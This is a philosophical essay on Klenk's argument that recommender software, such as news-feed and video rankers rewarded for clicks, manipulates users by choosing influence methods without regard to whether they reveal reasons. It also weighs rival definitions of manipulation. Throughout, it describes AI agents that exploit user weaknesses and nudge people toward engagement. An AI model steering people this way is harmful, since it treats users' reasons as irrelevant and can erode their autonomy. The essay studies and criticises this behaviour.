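# Do software agents manipulate their users? The argument from careless influence

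## Software agents whose reward depends on what users do

The argument from careless influence is a philosophical argument that some everyday software manipulates its users. Its standard example is the program that picks which posts a person sees next in a social media news feed. Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, set out the argument in *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online* (2020). He holds that such a program manipulates people when it steers them toward a behaviour without regard to whether its method shows them any reason for that behaviour.

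The public was suspicious of these systems before Klenk made his argument. In 2017 Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, described the thinking behind social media applications as "exploiting a vulnerability in human psychology". Klenk quotes the remark as a warning sign, but his own charge depends on how the program selects its method of influencing users, and doesn't require a vulnerability, harm or a lie.

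### The agent and its loop

Klenk took his account of the software from Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, three researchers at the University of Bristol. In *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (2018), they define an intelligent software agent (from here on, a software agent) as a program that uses a model of its environment to take actions that achieve its goals, and updates the model with information it gathers. In the cases they focus on, the environment includes a person, and the agent earns its reward only if that person performs a target behaviour, such as clicking, buying, continuing to play or going for a run. A website that lists its films alphabetically is not a software agent in this sense, because it has no model of its visitors and learns nothing from them.

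Every such interaction has three steps. Suppose a video app's recommender earns a reward for each click, and a man with a dripping tap opens the app. First, the recommender picks a few videos from a vast catalogue, using signals such as his location, the time of day and what he watched before. It may also control the videos' order, layout and timing. Second, the man clicks on a video or leaves. His response determines the recommender's reward and reveals something about what he knows and likes. Third, the recommender updates its model based on that response, and the cycle begins again.

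Burr and colleagues describe the agent's choice with the standard formula for expected utility. Utility here is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent, and they use the word interchangeably with "reward". The agent is in a situation *s* and can take any of several actions *a*. For each action it goes through the outcomes *s′* that might follow, multiplies the probability of each outcome by its utility, and adds up the products:

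EU(*a*, *s*) = Σ P(*s′* | *a*, *s*) × U(*a*, *s′*)

Σ means "add up over all possible outcomes *s′*", and P(*s′* | *a*, *s*) is the probability that *s′* follows if the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*. The agent takes the action with the highest total. P represents the agent's model of the world, and U represents its goals. Designers choose U and keep it fixed, while P can come from design, experiment or learning. A system's objective is the quantity that designers set or train it to maximise.

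An invented example shows how the choice of U changes what the recommender does. Suppose it can show the man either a repair tutorial, which he will click with probability 0.06, or a compilation of plumbing disasters, which he will click with probability 0.09. If a click is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, the tutorial scores 0.06 × 1 + 0.94 × 0 = 0.06 and the disasters score 0.09, so the recommender shows the disasters. Now let U count minutes watched, and suppose that someone who clicks watches the tutorial for eight minutes but the disasters for only two. The scores become 0.48 and 0.18, so the recommender shows the tutorial, though neither calculation includes whether the tap gets fixed.

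Google's advertising network, as Burr and colleagues described it in 2018, came fairly close to this idealised sum. While a page loaded, software ran an auction that combined the price of a click on each advertisement with the estimated probability that the particular user would click on it. Many other systems learn a shortcut from past responses, estimating directly how much reward an action tends to bring without working through its possible outcomes. They refine the estimate by mostly repeating what has worked and occasionally trying something else. This process can find a highly effective shortcut by chance and then exploit it, and people may struggle to work out afterwards what the shortcut is. A recommender could therefore come to rely on a weakness of its users without any designer having thought of it.

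### Ways of steering a user

The user and the agent cooperate to the extent that the user's goals match the agent's objective, and otherwise they partly compete. Burr and colleagues classify the agent's methods by which part of the user's decision they affect.

Coercion removes some of the user's available actions or attaches conditions to them. The paper's mild example is a promotional video that the user cannot skip, and another is a service that demands personal data before it grants access. Deception leaves the options unchanged but misrepresents their value. If the man with the tap clicks on "Fix any leak in ten seconds" and gets an advertisement for spanners, he has made a sensible choice based on a false claim.

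Burr and colleagues count all influence without coercion or deception as persuasion. Klenk uses the word more narrowly: for him, persuading people typically involves intending to show them reasons. Burr and colleagues divide persuasion into trading and nudging. In trading, the agent has some knowledge of what the user wants and offers options that it expects to benefit both sides, as when a recommender shows the repair tutorial because the man is likely to find it useful and therefore to click. The agent models the user's utility but does not adopt it as a goal, since the user's gain is a means to the agent's reward. An agent can therefore serve its users well and still have no concern for their reasons.

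Nudging targets the user's biases and mental shortcuts without changing the financial incentives or misdescribing the options. A recommender nudges the man if it draws him in by showing how many of his friends watched the disaster compilation. Nudges can also help people, as when a fitness tracker reminds its wearer of the bedtime he set himself. Some nudges are fixed features of a design, but a software agent can also adapt them to each user. Burr and colleagues cite a series of online studies from 2017, with 3.5 million participants, that tested advertisements matched to a person's extraversion or openness to experience. The matched advertisements drew up to 40 per cent more clicks and up to 50 per cent more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones. Those figures are the upper end of the results, but they show that presentation can change behaviour a good deal.

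Coercion, deception, trading and nudging all work with the user as he already is, but he may also change over months of use, because people learn from the interaction too. Burr and colleagues call such changes second-order effects. The agent's choices may alter his beliefs (his own P). For example, a reader who clicks on political articles gets more of the same, perhaps shifts his views to fit, and then clicks on more extreme articles. The agent's choices may also alter what he finds rewarding (his U), so that he returns to the app more and more often, perhaps compulsively. Both are feedback loops in which each round strengthens the next. Burr and colleagues present them as possible side effects, and they conceded that the research available in 2018 could not settle the question of addiction.

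This taxonomy has no separate category for manipulation. Under Klenk's test, whether a recommendation is manipulative depends on what governed the choice of method, and that might differ between two recommendations that are both trades or both nudges.

### Relevant to the user, or likely to be clicked

One can describe the recommender's goal as maximising relevance to the user or as maximising the click-through rate, a measure of how likely users are to click on what they see. Burr and colleagues observe that the technical literature often conflates the two. Designers treat a click as a sign of approval because asking people what they want is slow and disturbs them, while clicks are easy to collect. This practice rests on an assumption from economics that people's choices reveal their preferences.

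A click does not show why the person clicked. Burr and colleagues illustrate this with a 2012 experiment by Hensinger, Flaounas and Cristianini, who collected the most-clicked stories from six news outlets, including the BBC. They paired each story with a less popular one from the same section on the same day, and fitted a scoring function that predicted the more popular story from its headline and short description. When they applied the function learned from the BBC's audience to 33 outlets, it ranked tabloids such as the *Daily Mirror*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Sun* above the BBC. To explain why these people were reading the BBC at all, Burr and colleagues suggest that they did not go looking for tabloid-style stories but could not resist them on sight. On this account, the software learns "what they cannot resist" rather than what they want.

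The experiment is consistent with that suggestion but does not establish it. The function captured an audience's average taste in headlines, and a reader may enjoy an occasional lurid headline while sensibly preferring the BBC for news. Data on regret are more direct evidence, because they compare what users do with how they themselves judge it. Burr and colleagues cite figures from two organisations, Time Well Spent and Moment, showing that people used Facebook for an average of 59 minutes a day and that 64 per cent of its users regretted their use of it.

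The gap between clicks and relevance varies by product. A search engine can count a user's departure as success, since someone who has found the right link has no reason to stay. Recommenders on social networks do not seem designed for short visits, and companies that depend on advertising gain from heavy traffic, so they have an incentive to build agents that pursue clicks whether or not those clicks help users.

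### Klenk's three lines

An agent that rewards itself for clicks may thus fail to give people what they want. Klenk's complaint instead concerns people's reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, defines a reason as a consideration that counts in favour of someone's acting in a certain way. The tutorial shows how to replace a worn washer, and this is a reason for the man to watch it even if he never notices. A reason also need not be decisive. If a joke is funny, that is a reason to tell it, even if the embarrassment it would cause is a stronger reason to keep quiet. People can also have reasons to believe and to feel things.

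Philosophers call these normative reasons, to distinguish them from motivating reasons, the considerations on which a person actually acts. In the encyclopedia's example, a Chancellor introduces a tax on sugary drinks because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The tax's effect on child obesity may count in favour of it, but that is not why she introduced it. Klenk's argument is about normative reasons. A method of influence is reason-revealing if it shows people reasons they have for doing what the influencer asks. An accurate title on the repair tutorial does this, but a video that starts playing by itself, before the man has read anything about it, does not.

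With these terms in place, the argument is short:

1. If software agents attempt directed and careless influence on human users, then they manipulate them.
2. Some software agents attempt directed and careless influence on human users.
3. So some software agents manipulate human users.

Influence is directed if it aims at a particular response, and careless if the influencer chooses the method without regard to whether it is reason-revealing. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. The requirement that influence be directed also narrows the charge. If a feed makes its readers' politics more extreme only as a by-product of pursuing clicks, that change is an accident by Klenk's definition, however bad it is, and the charge has to rest on the pursuit of clicks.

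The word "manipulate" in the conclusion refers to what the influencer does. It ordinarily suggests that somebody fell for something, but on Klenk's account of manipulative action the attempt is enough. If the recommender uses a careless method to put the disaster compilation in front of the man and he scrolls past it, the recommender has still acted manipulatively, even though the man is unharmed. Klenk leaves open what it takes for a person to be manipulated, so his argument could be sound even if few users ever were. Proof that a recommender changes what people do would not establish the second premise, since a good adviser does that too.

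Klenk thinks that manipulative action is, other things being equal, worse than influence that reveals reasons. But he uses "manipulative" in a largely neutral sense and does not claim that every manipulative agent is morally bad.

Both premises are in dispute. The first depends on a definition of manipulation, and philosophers have not agreed on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. It adds a group of writers who doubt that any definition will work. One of the most influential rivals to Klenk's view is the claim that manipulation is hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum defend it in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), with online technology specifically in mind. Klenk replied in *(Online)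 manipulation* (2021) that manipulation is sometimes done in the open.

The second premise raises the question of whether a program can aim at anything. It also raises the question of whether an agent that maximises engagement, meaning measured activity such as clicks, viewing time and return visits, could also aim to show people their reasons. Klenk thinks the first aim crowds out the second. He admitted in 2020 that there was little evidence about which systems in use fit the description. Most research had looked at users, and very little at what the agents or their designers intended. He relied mainly on the review by Burr and colleagues and on the advertising-based business models of companies such as Facebook and Google, from which he inferred that their agents maximise engagement.

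## Manipulation as influence that disregards a person's reasons

The first premise of the argument holds only if directed and careless influence is enough for manipulation. To support it, Klenk defines manipulative action. Let M be the influencer, S the person M wants to influence, *b* a behaviour and *m* a method. M aims to manipulate S only if M meets two conditions:

- *Aim:* M aims to have S exhibit some behaviour *b* through some method *m*.
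- *Disregard:* M disregards whether *m* reveals eventually existing reasons for *b* to S.

The aim condition requires the influence to be directed, so a passenger whose yawn makes everyone else in the carriage yawn has not manipulated them. The disregard condition matters most, and its terms need some explanation.

A method is anything M does to get *b* from S, including remarks, gestures and omissions, such as leaving a friend's calls unanswered to make her come round and apologise. "Eventually" here means "possibly", like the German *eventuell*. M can meet the condition whether or not S has reasons for *b*, and even if M knows that S has excellent ones. Klenk's examples are parents, and officials who arrange choices for the public's benefit. They often care about people's reasons but pick a method without caring whether it shows those reasons, because a small child could not follow them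 or because another method works better.

Klenk explains "reveal" by contrasting manipulation with persuasion. Someone who offers an argument wants to bring about a change and wants the other person to see that the change is reasonable. Klenk counts even an appeal to authority as persuasion, such as telling a smoker to stop because the experts agree that smoking causes cancer. A speaker who intends her words to convey the reason has not manipulated her listener, even if he wasn't paying attention.

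The word "careless" is slightly unfortunate, because Klenk means disregard and explicitly excludes sloppiness. He compares the manipulator to a man who is careless of his reputation, in that he makes no effort to shape what people think of him, though they may end up thinking very well of him. An advertiser can carefully test forty versions of a slogan and still be careless in this sense if none of the testing is about whether the slogan shows anyone a reason to buy.

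Klenk likens this attitude to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense (*On Bullshit*, 2005). A liar intends to communicate something false, while a bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) places manipulation closer to bullshit than to lying, because the manipulator need not want anyone to reason badly. Klenk also extends Frankfurt's idea to things that assert nothing, such as a smell or a page layout, which cannot be bullshit but can be careless methods of influence. Because manipulators lack concern for reasons, not necessarily for truth, they can manipulate people with true statements. An estate agent might do so by truthfully telling a buyer that a famous footballer grew up next door.

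### From carelessness to indifference

The words "only if" make the two conditions necessary for manipulation, but the argument's first premise needs them to be sufficient. A drink is champagne only if it contains alcohol, but beer contains alcohol and isn't champagne. Klenk stipulates that the conditions are sufficient just after the definition, where he writes that he will call an agent manipulative whenever it meets the criteria. *(Online) manipulation*, published a year later, has "if and only if" in the definition itself, so the first premise follows directly. Yet the same paper ends by leaving a full list of necessary and sufficient conditions to future work.

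The 2021 definition also widens the aim condition from what S does to what S does, thinks or feels. This makes little difference for a recommender rewarded for clicks, but a large one for a politician who wants voters to feel afraid. Many everyday attempts to change someone's mood also meet the wider condition.

Klenk then changed his word for the missing concern. In 2022 he called manipulation a kind of negligence, a word he had ruled out two years before. Taken at face value, negligence would cover a doctor who wants to explain a treatment but botches the explanation because she has not prepared. Klenk seems not to have meant this, since his negligent manipulator chooses a method because it is effective and not because it reveals reasons, which the doctor does not do. He has since settled on "indifference". In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) explains that "carelessness" made readers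 think of lazy people, when the typical manipulator is a schemer who plans every step.

The test itself changed along with the new word. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, counts purposeful influence as manipulation if it "is not explained by the aim to reveal reasons" to the other person. His example is a politician who puts a picture of foreign-looking people in an advertisement because it will stir up racial hatred, not because it shows voters any reason to vote for him. Whether the influence is manipulative depends on why the influencer chose the method. An organisation that explains its algorithm in a video acts manipulatively if it chose video to win favour with users, but not if it chose video because videos help people learn, even if the resulting videos are identical.

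Klenk has therefore described the missing concern in at least three ways: M disregards whether the method reveals reasons, M would have chosen the method even if it had revealed none, or the aim of revealing reasons does not explain M's choice. These descriptions give the same result in most cases, but not all.

Suppose a father wants his daughter to apply to the local university, which is cheap and has a fine chemistry department. She rejects whatever he argues for, so he tells her that she would never get in. He chooses this taunt because it keeps the real reasons out of the conversation. Read literally, the disregard condition doesn't count the taunt as manipulation, because he paid close attention to whether his method would reveal her reasons and made sure that it didn't. The explanatory test does count it, because no aim of revealing reasons explains the taunt. That is surely the better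 verdict, and Klenk's own 2020 commentary supports it by describing the manipulator as lacking an intention to reveal reasons. "Disregard" therefore has to mean the absence of that aim, which a manipulator can lack even while paying close attention to whether his method reveals reasons.

Mixed motives raise a different difficulty. Suppose a nurse chooses a vaccination leaflet both because it gives patients the clearest account of why to have the injection and because it raises uptake more than any other leaflet. She would have used it even if it had explained nothing, provided it raised uptake just as much. She therefore manipulates her patients by the test of what she would have done, but not by the explanatory test, since the wish to inform them is part of why she chose the leaflet. In a footnote to the 2023 paper, Klenk tentatively suggests a middle position, on which the motive to reveal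 reasons need not be the only or the main one, but must be a real cause of the choice and remain one across a range of altered circumstances. He wants to capture the thought that manipulators give up the aim of revealing reasons too easily. He does not say how wide the range must be, and whether the nurse manipulates her patients depends on it.

An advantage of the test of what the influencer would have done is that an outsider can apply it, at least in principle. *(Online) manipulation* applies it to Headspace, a meditation app that sends its users "Mindful Moments" messages. The question is whether the designers would have chosen these messages if the messages had not shown users any reason to be mindful. Klenk writes that the messages are manipulative if the answer is "no". This looks like a slip for "yes", since designers who want engagement above all else would have sent the messages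 regardless.

In every version, whether influence is manipulative depends only on facts about the influencer. Klenk calls this the narrow reading and contrasts it with a wider one on which facts about the target would count too. He accepts that, on the narrow reading, an honest attempt to show people reasons is not manipulative even if it leaves them baffled. He also accepts that influence with some other aim is manipulative even if, by luck, it shows them excellent reasons. He defends the reading by comparing manipulation with deception, since a deceiver can also cause a true belief by accident.

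### Four test cases

Klenk supports the definition mainly by applying it to examples. In one, the advertising manager of a home detergent tries to raise sales with video clips suggesting that it cleans better than its rivals. Nobody has evidence that it does, and the manager doesn't care, because he never meant the clips to show buyers a reason. Most people would agree that he acts manipulatively. But the example doesn't show whether they would say so because he disregards buyers' reasons or because the clips mislead. A better test would keep the manager's attitude and make the detergent the best on the market. He would still be a manipulator under the definition, though intuitions are probably weaker in that case.

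In the next case, a school board wants its pupils to eat better and rearranges the cafeteria so that the healthy dishes catch the eye. The pupils have reasons to eat those dishes, and the board knows it, but it has not chosen the arrangement to show them those reasons. Klenk counts this as manipulation and considers that a merit of the definition, because some people feel that nudges manipulate even when they improve people's choices. Others will not see the rearrangement as manipulation. The cafeteria must put something at eye level, and the same counter could result from different aims or from chance. Under the definition, a board that puts salad there to increase sales manipulates, but a cook who puts it there by chance does not, and neither does a board that puts it there so that pupils can see how fresh it is.

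The philosopher Anne Barnhill gives the example of a house that smells of cookies. You bake before a viewing of the house you are selling, knowing that the smell will make visitors like the place more and be more inclined to buy it. You have made no claim, so you have not lied. But the smell gives nobody a reason to buy the house, and you chose it anyway, so you have acted manipulatively. Of the four cases, this one best isolates the disregard condition. It also shows that whether a method reveals reasons depends on the target behaviour. A baker who lets the smell of baking drift into the street may well want passers-by to notice that the bread is fresh, which is a reason to buy bread.

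In the remaining case, Little Daniel does not want to go to bed, and his mother promises him chocolate tomorrow if he goes now. Klenk classes this as manipulation too, but it does not fit the definition well. The promised chocolate gives Daniel a reason to go to bed, and his mother does not disregard whether her method shows him that reason, because the promise works only if he understands it.

To count Daniel's mother as manipulative, Klenk has to restrict the relevant reasons to those that exist independently of the influence, such as Daniel's need for sleep. The phrase "eventually existing reasons" can be read this way but does not have to be. The restriction is also a problem because wages and discounts create new reasons too. A bakery that offers £15 an hour to someone who would otherwise stay at home influences that person in the same way that Daniel's mother influences him. Elsewhere,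 commenting on Burr and colleagues' distinction between trading and nudging, Klenk agrees that nudging is more manipulative, because anyone who trades has to represent what the other person has reason to do. If Daniel's mother is trading, her promise should be a milder case of manipulation, or perhaps not manipulation at all.

### Background music, speed bumps and threats

Daniel's case raises the most obvious objection, that the definition is far too broad. Some supposed counterexamples fail. A comedian who tells a good joke because it is funny shows the audience a reason to be amused, since the joke itself merits laughter, whereas a producer who adds recorded laughter to a weak sitcom does not. A red traffic light is not a counterexample either. It signals that the law requires drivers to stop and that others may be crossing, and engineers choose it because drivers understand the signal.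 The light is at least as close to a full explanation as the remark about what experts think of smoking.

Other examples count more heavily against the account. Suppose a host puts on quiet jazz so that his guests will relax. The account has included feelings among the targets of influence since 2021, and the music doesn't make the guests aware of a reason to relax, such as being among friends, so the account implies that the host manipulates them. A speed bump gives drivers a reason to slow down, the jolt, but doesn't make them aware of the school behind the hedge, which is why the council wants them to slow down. Whether the council manipulates them depends on whether a reason that the influencer has manufactured counts, the same question that Daniel's chocolate raised. If the council instead paints lines across the road at ever shorter intervals, so that drivers feel they are going faster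 than they are, it manipulates them on any reading of the account.

Coercion follows the same pattern. An armed robber gives his victim a very good reason to hand over her wallet and makes sure that she sees it. If manufactured reasons count, the robber does not manipulate her, and coercion remains separate from manipulation. If they do not count, the threat is a careless method, and the robber manipulates her too. *(Online) manipulation* leans toward the second outcome. It allows that manipulation may be a broad category that includes coercion, with coercion distinguished by the use of force and the loss of agency. Klenk says that this meets the demand for a boundary, because nobody had specified how to draw one. However, it requires giving up the common assumption that manipulation is what people resort to when they do not coerce.

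Klenk's more recent examples widen the category further. He suggests that a company's openness about its algorithm may be manipulative if the company chose the form of its explanation to satisfy a regulator, or merely because that form came with a software library the developers were already using. A developer who accepts a default is hard to see as a manipulator. She may not count as one under the aim condition if she had no particular response from users in mind, but Klenk does not make that point.

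He accepts that the definition is broad. In 2020 he granted that it covers more than people are used to, though he did not think it unreasonably broad. A year later he conceded that it makes very many economic transactions manipulative, because sellers do not generally aim to reveal buyers' reasons. By 2024 he listed the danger of classifying generative AI systems too broadly among the open problems of his view. His main answer throughout has been that he uses the word "manipulative" neutrally. Calling the seller, the host or Daniel's mother manipulative describes how they chose their method. Whether they did wrong is a separate question, and the answer will often be no.

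This reply answers the complaint that the definition implies dinner parties are wrong, because Klenk can say that it doesn't imply anything is wrong. But someone can also object that the definition misdescribes dinner parties, since people who know the host's motives would not say that he manipulated his guests, even if they meant no criticism by the word. Klenk is not in a good position to dismiss such judgements, because his own case for the definition begins with what people find it natural to say about detergent clips and cafeterias. He could give up the appeal to ordinary usage and treat "manipulation" as a technical term for influence that meets his two conditions. The first premise would then be true by stipulation, but the conclusion that software manipulates its users would be far less alarming than it sounds.

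### Honest but one-sided

The definition may also be too narrow. Suppose a recruiter for a doctoral programme believes in what she is offering. She accurately describes the stipend, the freedom and the good supervision to applicants, and she chooses a long conversation over a glossy brochure because she wants them to understand these advantages. She does not mention that half the students leave without a degree. She directs her influence at a response, and the aim of revealing reasons explains her method. The disregard condition concerns only reasons *for* the behaviour, and she has revealed those. By the 2020 and 2021 definitions she does not manipulate the applicants, though one who later learned about the drop-out rate would have cause to feel manipulated.

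This advocate cares that the applicants see real reasons, although she has left out the rest. Some one-sided advocates are indifferent and care only whether their reasons work on the listener, but her one-sidedness doesn't show that she is secretly indifferent too.

Klenk's later wording suggests a way to include the recruiter. Klenk (2024), in *Liberty, Manipulation, and Algorithmic Transparency*, describes an ideal on which there are reasons for and against adopting a belief, desire or emotion, and influence should aim to reveal "those reasons". A recruiter guided by this ideal would have mentioned the drop-out rate. The amendment seems right in her case, but it strengthens the first objection. A barrister's job is to present one side of a case, and a campaigner with thirty seconds on a doorstep also presents only one side. If influencers must aim to reveal the reasons on both sides, the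 barrister and the campaigner manipulate too, unless the setting excuses them because everyone knows that someone else will speak for the other side. Klenk does not discuss such settings. A recommender that shows a user one item at a time, with nobody to argue against that item, would not have this excuse.

### What is wrong with careless influence

Because the definition is morally neutral, it avoids one kind of objection but doesn't show why manipulation is wrong. Klenk partly addresses this. He calls the concept "slightly moralised" and offers respect, autonomy and well-being as grounds for thinking manipulative action worse, other things being equal.

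The simplest argument appeals to respect. Careless influence, unlike persuasion, does not treat people as able to judge for themselves. Klenk connects this with moral responsibility, which on many accounts consists partly in being able to respond to reasons. Influencing someone without caring whether she sees any reasons ignores the capacity that makes her responsible for what she does.

Autonomy means, roughly, governing one's life by one's own judgement. Klenk argues that people who are often subject to careless influence will have fewer opportunities to weigh their reasons, and so less practice at it. He compares this to paternalism. If one person always makes another's decisions, the other may be content for now but become worse at making decisions later. Klenk predicts this loss of autonomy as an effect of careless influence, but does not include it in his definition of manipulation.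 In 2022 he went further and denied any conceptual link between being manipulated and being less than fully autonomous.

Klenk then turns from autonomy to well-being, or what makes a life go well for the person living it, and considers the main philosophical theories of it. Objective-list theories hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, and many of the lists include autonomy. If autonomy is on such a list, careless influence directly damages well-being insofar as it damages autonomy. Other theories identify well-being with pleasure, the satisfaction of desires or satisfaction with one's life. For these, Klenk argues indirectly, citing psychological research, including Reis and colleagues (2000) and Ryan and Deci (2000), as evidence that autonomy contributes to happiness and life satisfaction.

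Careless influence is supposed to make people's lives worse by reducing their autonomy. The psychological research concerns how having more or less autonomy affects people, but it does not show that people have less autonomy because others choose methods of influence without regard to reasons. Klenk says that "we should expect" this, and perhaps we should, but that depends on how often careless methods leave people uninformed, which the narrow reading treats as a separate matter.

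The narrow reading also raises a deeper difficulty about why manipulation is wrong when it harms no one. A man who scrolls past an autoplaying video has lost nothing, yet on Klenk's account the attempt was already manipulative. A shopper who learns something useful from an advertisement aimed only at sales has gained. Nothing bad happened to either of them, so autonomy and well-being can't explain what was wrong with the influence. Klenk partly concedes this when he says that manipulation would matter much less in a world of omniscient and perfectly rational beings, because it would make no discernible difference to its targets. The appeal to respect still applies in such cases, since it concerns the influencer's attitude, however the attempt turns out. That may be enough to fault a person, but it's less clear what it would mean for a news feed, as opposed to the company that runs it, to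 fail to respect someone.

The clause "other things being equal" matters more than it seems to. As Klenk explains it, if a non-manipulative method would be just as efficient and safe, one ought to prefer it, and choosing the manipulative one is a moral failing of some degree. Suppose a recommender is meant to get a man to watch a repair tutorial. It can start the video automatically, which works on nine users in a hundred, or show an accurate title, which works on six. The methods are not equally effective, so the principle does not apply. Influencers usually resort to careless methods because they work better, so the principle as it stands condemns only people who disregard reasons when they have nothing to gain by it.

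To cover the ordinary case, an account would have to say how much extra effectiveness justifies disregarding someone's reasons, and whether it matters that the influencer benefits. It probably does, since a parent who shouts to get a child out of the road has a far better excuse than a company that gets three more viewers in a hundred. Klenk's framework allows such judgements because *(Online) manipulation* treats manipulation as all or nothing but its wrongness as a matter of degree. He has not said how to measure that degree, and the 2023 paper still lists what makes indifferent influence wrong among the questions for future work.

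In the 2022 chapter, however, Klenk takes a position that is hard to call neutral. He focuses on the person being influenced and proposes that someone's behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the relevant sense. Othello kills his wife because Iago has led him to believe that she was unfaithful, and Iago's disregard of Othello's reasons is the injustice that explains the belief. If Othello had come to the same belief through a bad dream, he would have been wrong but not manipulated. A causal connection to an injustice is not always enough. In an example from the philosopher David Enoch, a hostage in a cellar that contains only a piano comes to love playing it. An injustice put her there, but Klenk denies that it explains her love of the piano in the relevant sense, because she would have come to love it in similar circumstances without the injustice.

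To make this account fit nudges and flirtation, Klenk writes that manipulative behaviour "constitutes an injustice", though the injustice may be trivial and the behaviour permissible all things considered. This is consistent with the claim of neutrality if "neutral" means only that the overall verdict stays open. But it considerably weakens the reply to the breadth objection. It was easy to accept that the host who plays jazz manipulates his guests when the label implied no wrongdoing. Now the label implies that he does them a small injustice, which seems false. Klenk can keep either the broad category or the claim that manipulation is always an injustice, and would do better to give up the latter. Only some careless influence wrongs people, and the definition alone does not identify which.

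### Franke and the two kinds of liberty

A worry about where such moral judgements might lead prompted an exchange in *Philosophy & Technology*. Wang argued there in 2022 that openness about an algorithm can itself manipulate people. His example was the FICO credit score, which over 90 per cent of American lenders use. Klenk agreed in 2023 but attributed the manipulation to indifference. Franke replied to both in 2024, drawing on the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Berlin distinguished negative liberty, which is freedom from external constraints, from positive liberty, which is living in line with one's "higher self". He valued positive liberty but thought it dangerous to promote, because those in power can claim to know people's higher selves better than the people themselves do.

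In his response, Klenk reports Franke's argument that, on the indifference view, avoiding manipulation means aiming to improve people's decisions by revealing reasons to them. According to Franke, this amounts to increasing their positive liberty, if only indirectly. Franke concludes that anyone who tries to protect the public from indifferent influence takes on the risk that Berlin described, and may have to interpret the ideal of an autonomous self in ways that are hard to reconcile with due process and the rule of law.

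Klenk answers that his view is closer to negative liberty. Franke had associated negative liberty with having enough information of sufficient quality, and quality depends on the audience. It may be accurate to tell someone that an algorithm's output determines their credit rating, but this is useless if they don't know what a credit rating is. Revealing reasons is therefore part of informing people properly. Klenk borrows the philosopher Ian Carter's image of negative liberty as the number of doors open to you, and adds that you need to know where the doors are. This is an effective answer to Franke because it uses his own premise. It would be less effective against Berlin, because ignorance of credit ratings is not obviously an external constraint.

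He also argues that the indifference view would not carry Berlin's risk even if it did belong with positive liberty. It sets an ideal for how people form their beliefs, desires and emotions, without prescribing which ones a higher self would have. Versions of positive liberty that are neutral about content in this way may escape Berlin's objection. This is the stronger reply, but applying the view in practice is not fully neutral about content, because an official checking whether a company tried to show its users their reasons needs some idea of what those reasons are. She could look only at the company's motives, as the narrow reading permits, but motives are hard to prove, and Franke's concern about due process would apply there too.

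Klenk closes by suggesting that Franke's worry, if sound, would apply to all of AI ethics, where writers constantly appeal to values that are hard to interpret. But this wider scope does not make the worry less serious.

A concession about the definition does the most to reduce it. The reply begins by calling manipulation "a morally dubious form of social influence", but then says that the indifference view prescribes no fixed moral response. A company might choose its explanation of an algorithm for the wrong reasons and still inform its users well, and its conduct might then be permissible. Critics who want to restrict manipulative transparency therefore need a further ethical argument. Critics who want to restrict a recommender would need one too, even after showing that it meets both of Klenk's conditions.

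## Rival definitions of manipulation, applied to one recommender

A critic who defines manipulation differently can accept everything Klenk says about how recommenders choose their methods and still deny that recommenders manipulate anyone. Applying each definition to the same recommender shows how much the choice of definition matters. The example here is a hypothetical video app whose feed ranks videos by how many minutes it predicts each user will watch. The company explains this in plain words on a help page. Ruth opens the app at ten one evening to find out how to prune a pear tree, and the feed gives her a good answer. It then shows her a documentary about lighthouses, which she is glad to have seen, and several clips that she has forgotten by morning. She goes to bed an hour later than she intended.

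For Klenk, whether the recommender is manipulative depends on whether its method was chosen in order to show Ruth her reasons, so neither the help page nor the documentary settles the question. His rivals think it depends on other facts.

Robert Noggle, a philosopher at Central Michigan University, wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, which surveys most of these rival definitions. He also defends his own theory in his book *Manipulation* (2025). Cass Sunstein of Harvard University published another book called *Manipulation* in the same year. Shlomo Cohen opposes Noggle in *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation* (2025), where he denies that manipulation has a definition of the usual kind. Noggle and Cohen continue the argument in papers in the Journal of Practical Ethics' *Forthcoming Articles & Letters* (2026).

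### Hidden influence

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which means intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities as decision-makers. An influence is covert if the target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting her decision. A driver who ignores a billboard is therefore not under hidden influence, because she could see the billboard by looking up.

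The definition works well for lies and for many subtler tricks. In one of the paper's examples, someone who wants a clean house tells their partner, falsely, that the partner's mother is coming to visit. The partner's decision to clean is sensible but based on a false belief. Susser and colleagues treat deception as one kind of manipulation and include others that create no false belief, such as playing on a desire without the target noticing. Their view explains why people feel played when they discover such a trick, since they learn that they did not understand their own motives. It also distinguishes between nudges. A nutrition label openly informs people, so it is not manipulative, but placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is, because it works outside diners' awareness.

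Ruth's feed is harder to classify. She isn't thinking about the ranking rule as she watches, but she could easily look it up. She could not easily find out why the feed chose lighthouses for her at twenty past ten, or which of her habits led it to predict that she would stay. The definition leaves open how much she must be able to discover. If she must be able to trace the particular choice, the feed's influence is hidden, but so is much ordinary influence, since few people could say exactly why a friend's recommendation appealed to them. It seems more reasonable to require only that she can learn what the feed is built to get from her and roughly how. On that reading, the help page is enough to show that the feed does not manipulate her.

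Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, mention how defenders of the view could resist this conclusion. People may know in a detached way that a platform is steering them and yet, in another sense, not know it while they are absorbed. Even if Ruth read the help page last year, it may not protect her at eleven at night. But film-goers forget about the director in much the same way, and that does not show that the director manipulates them.

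### Manipulation in plain sight

A more basic objection is that some manipulators hide nothing. Anne Barnhill describes Janice, who has booked a trip to New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he thinks she should. Janice cancels the trip out of guilt, even though she may have known exactly what Mike was doing and why.

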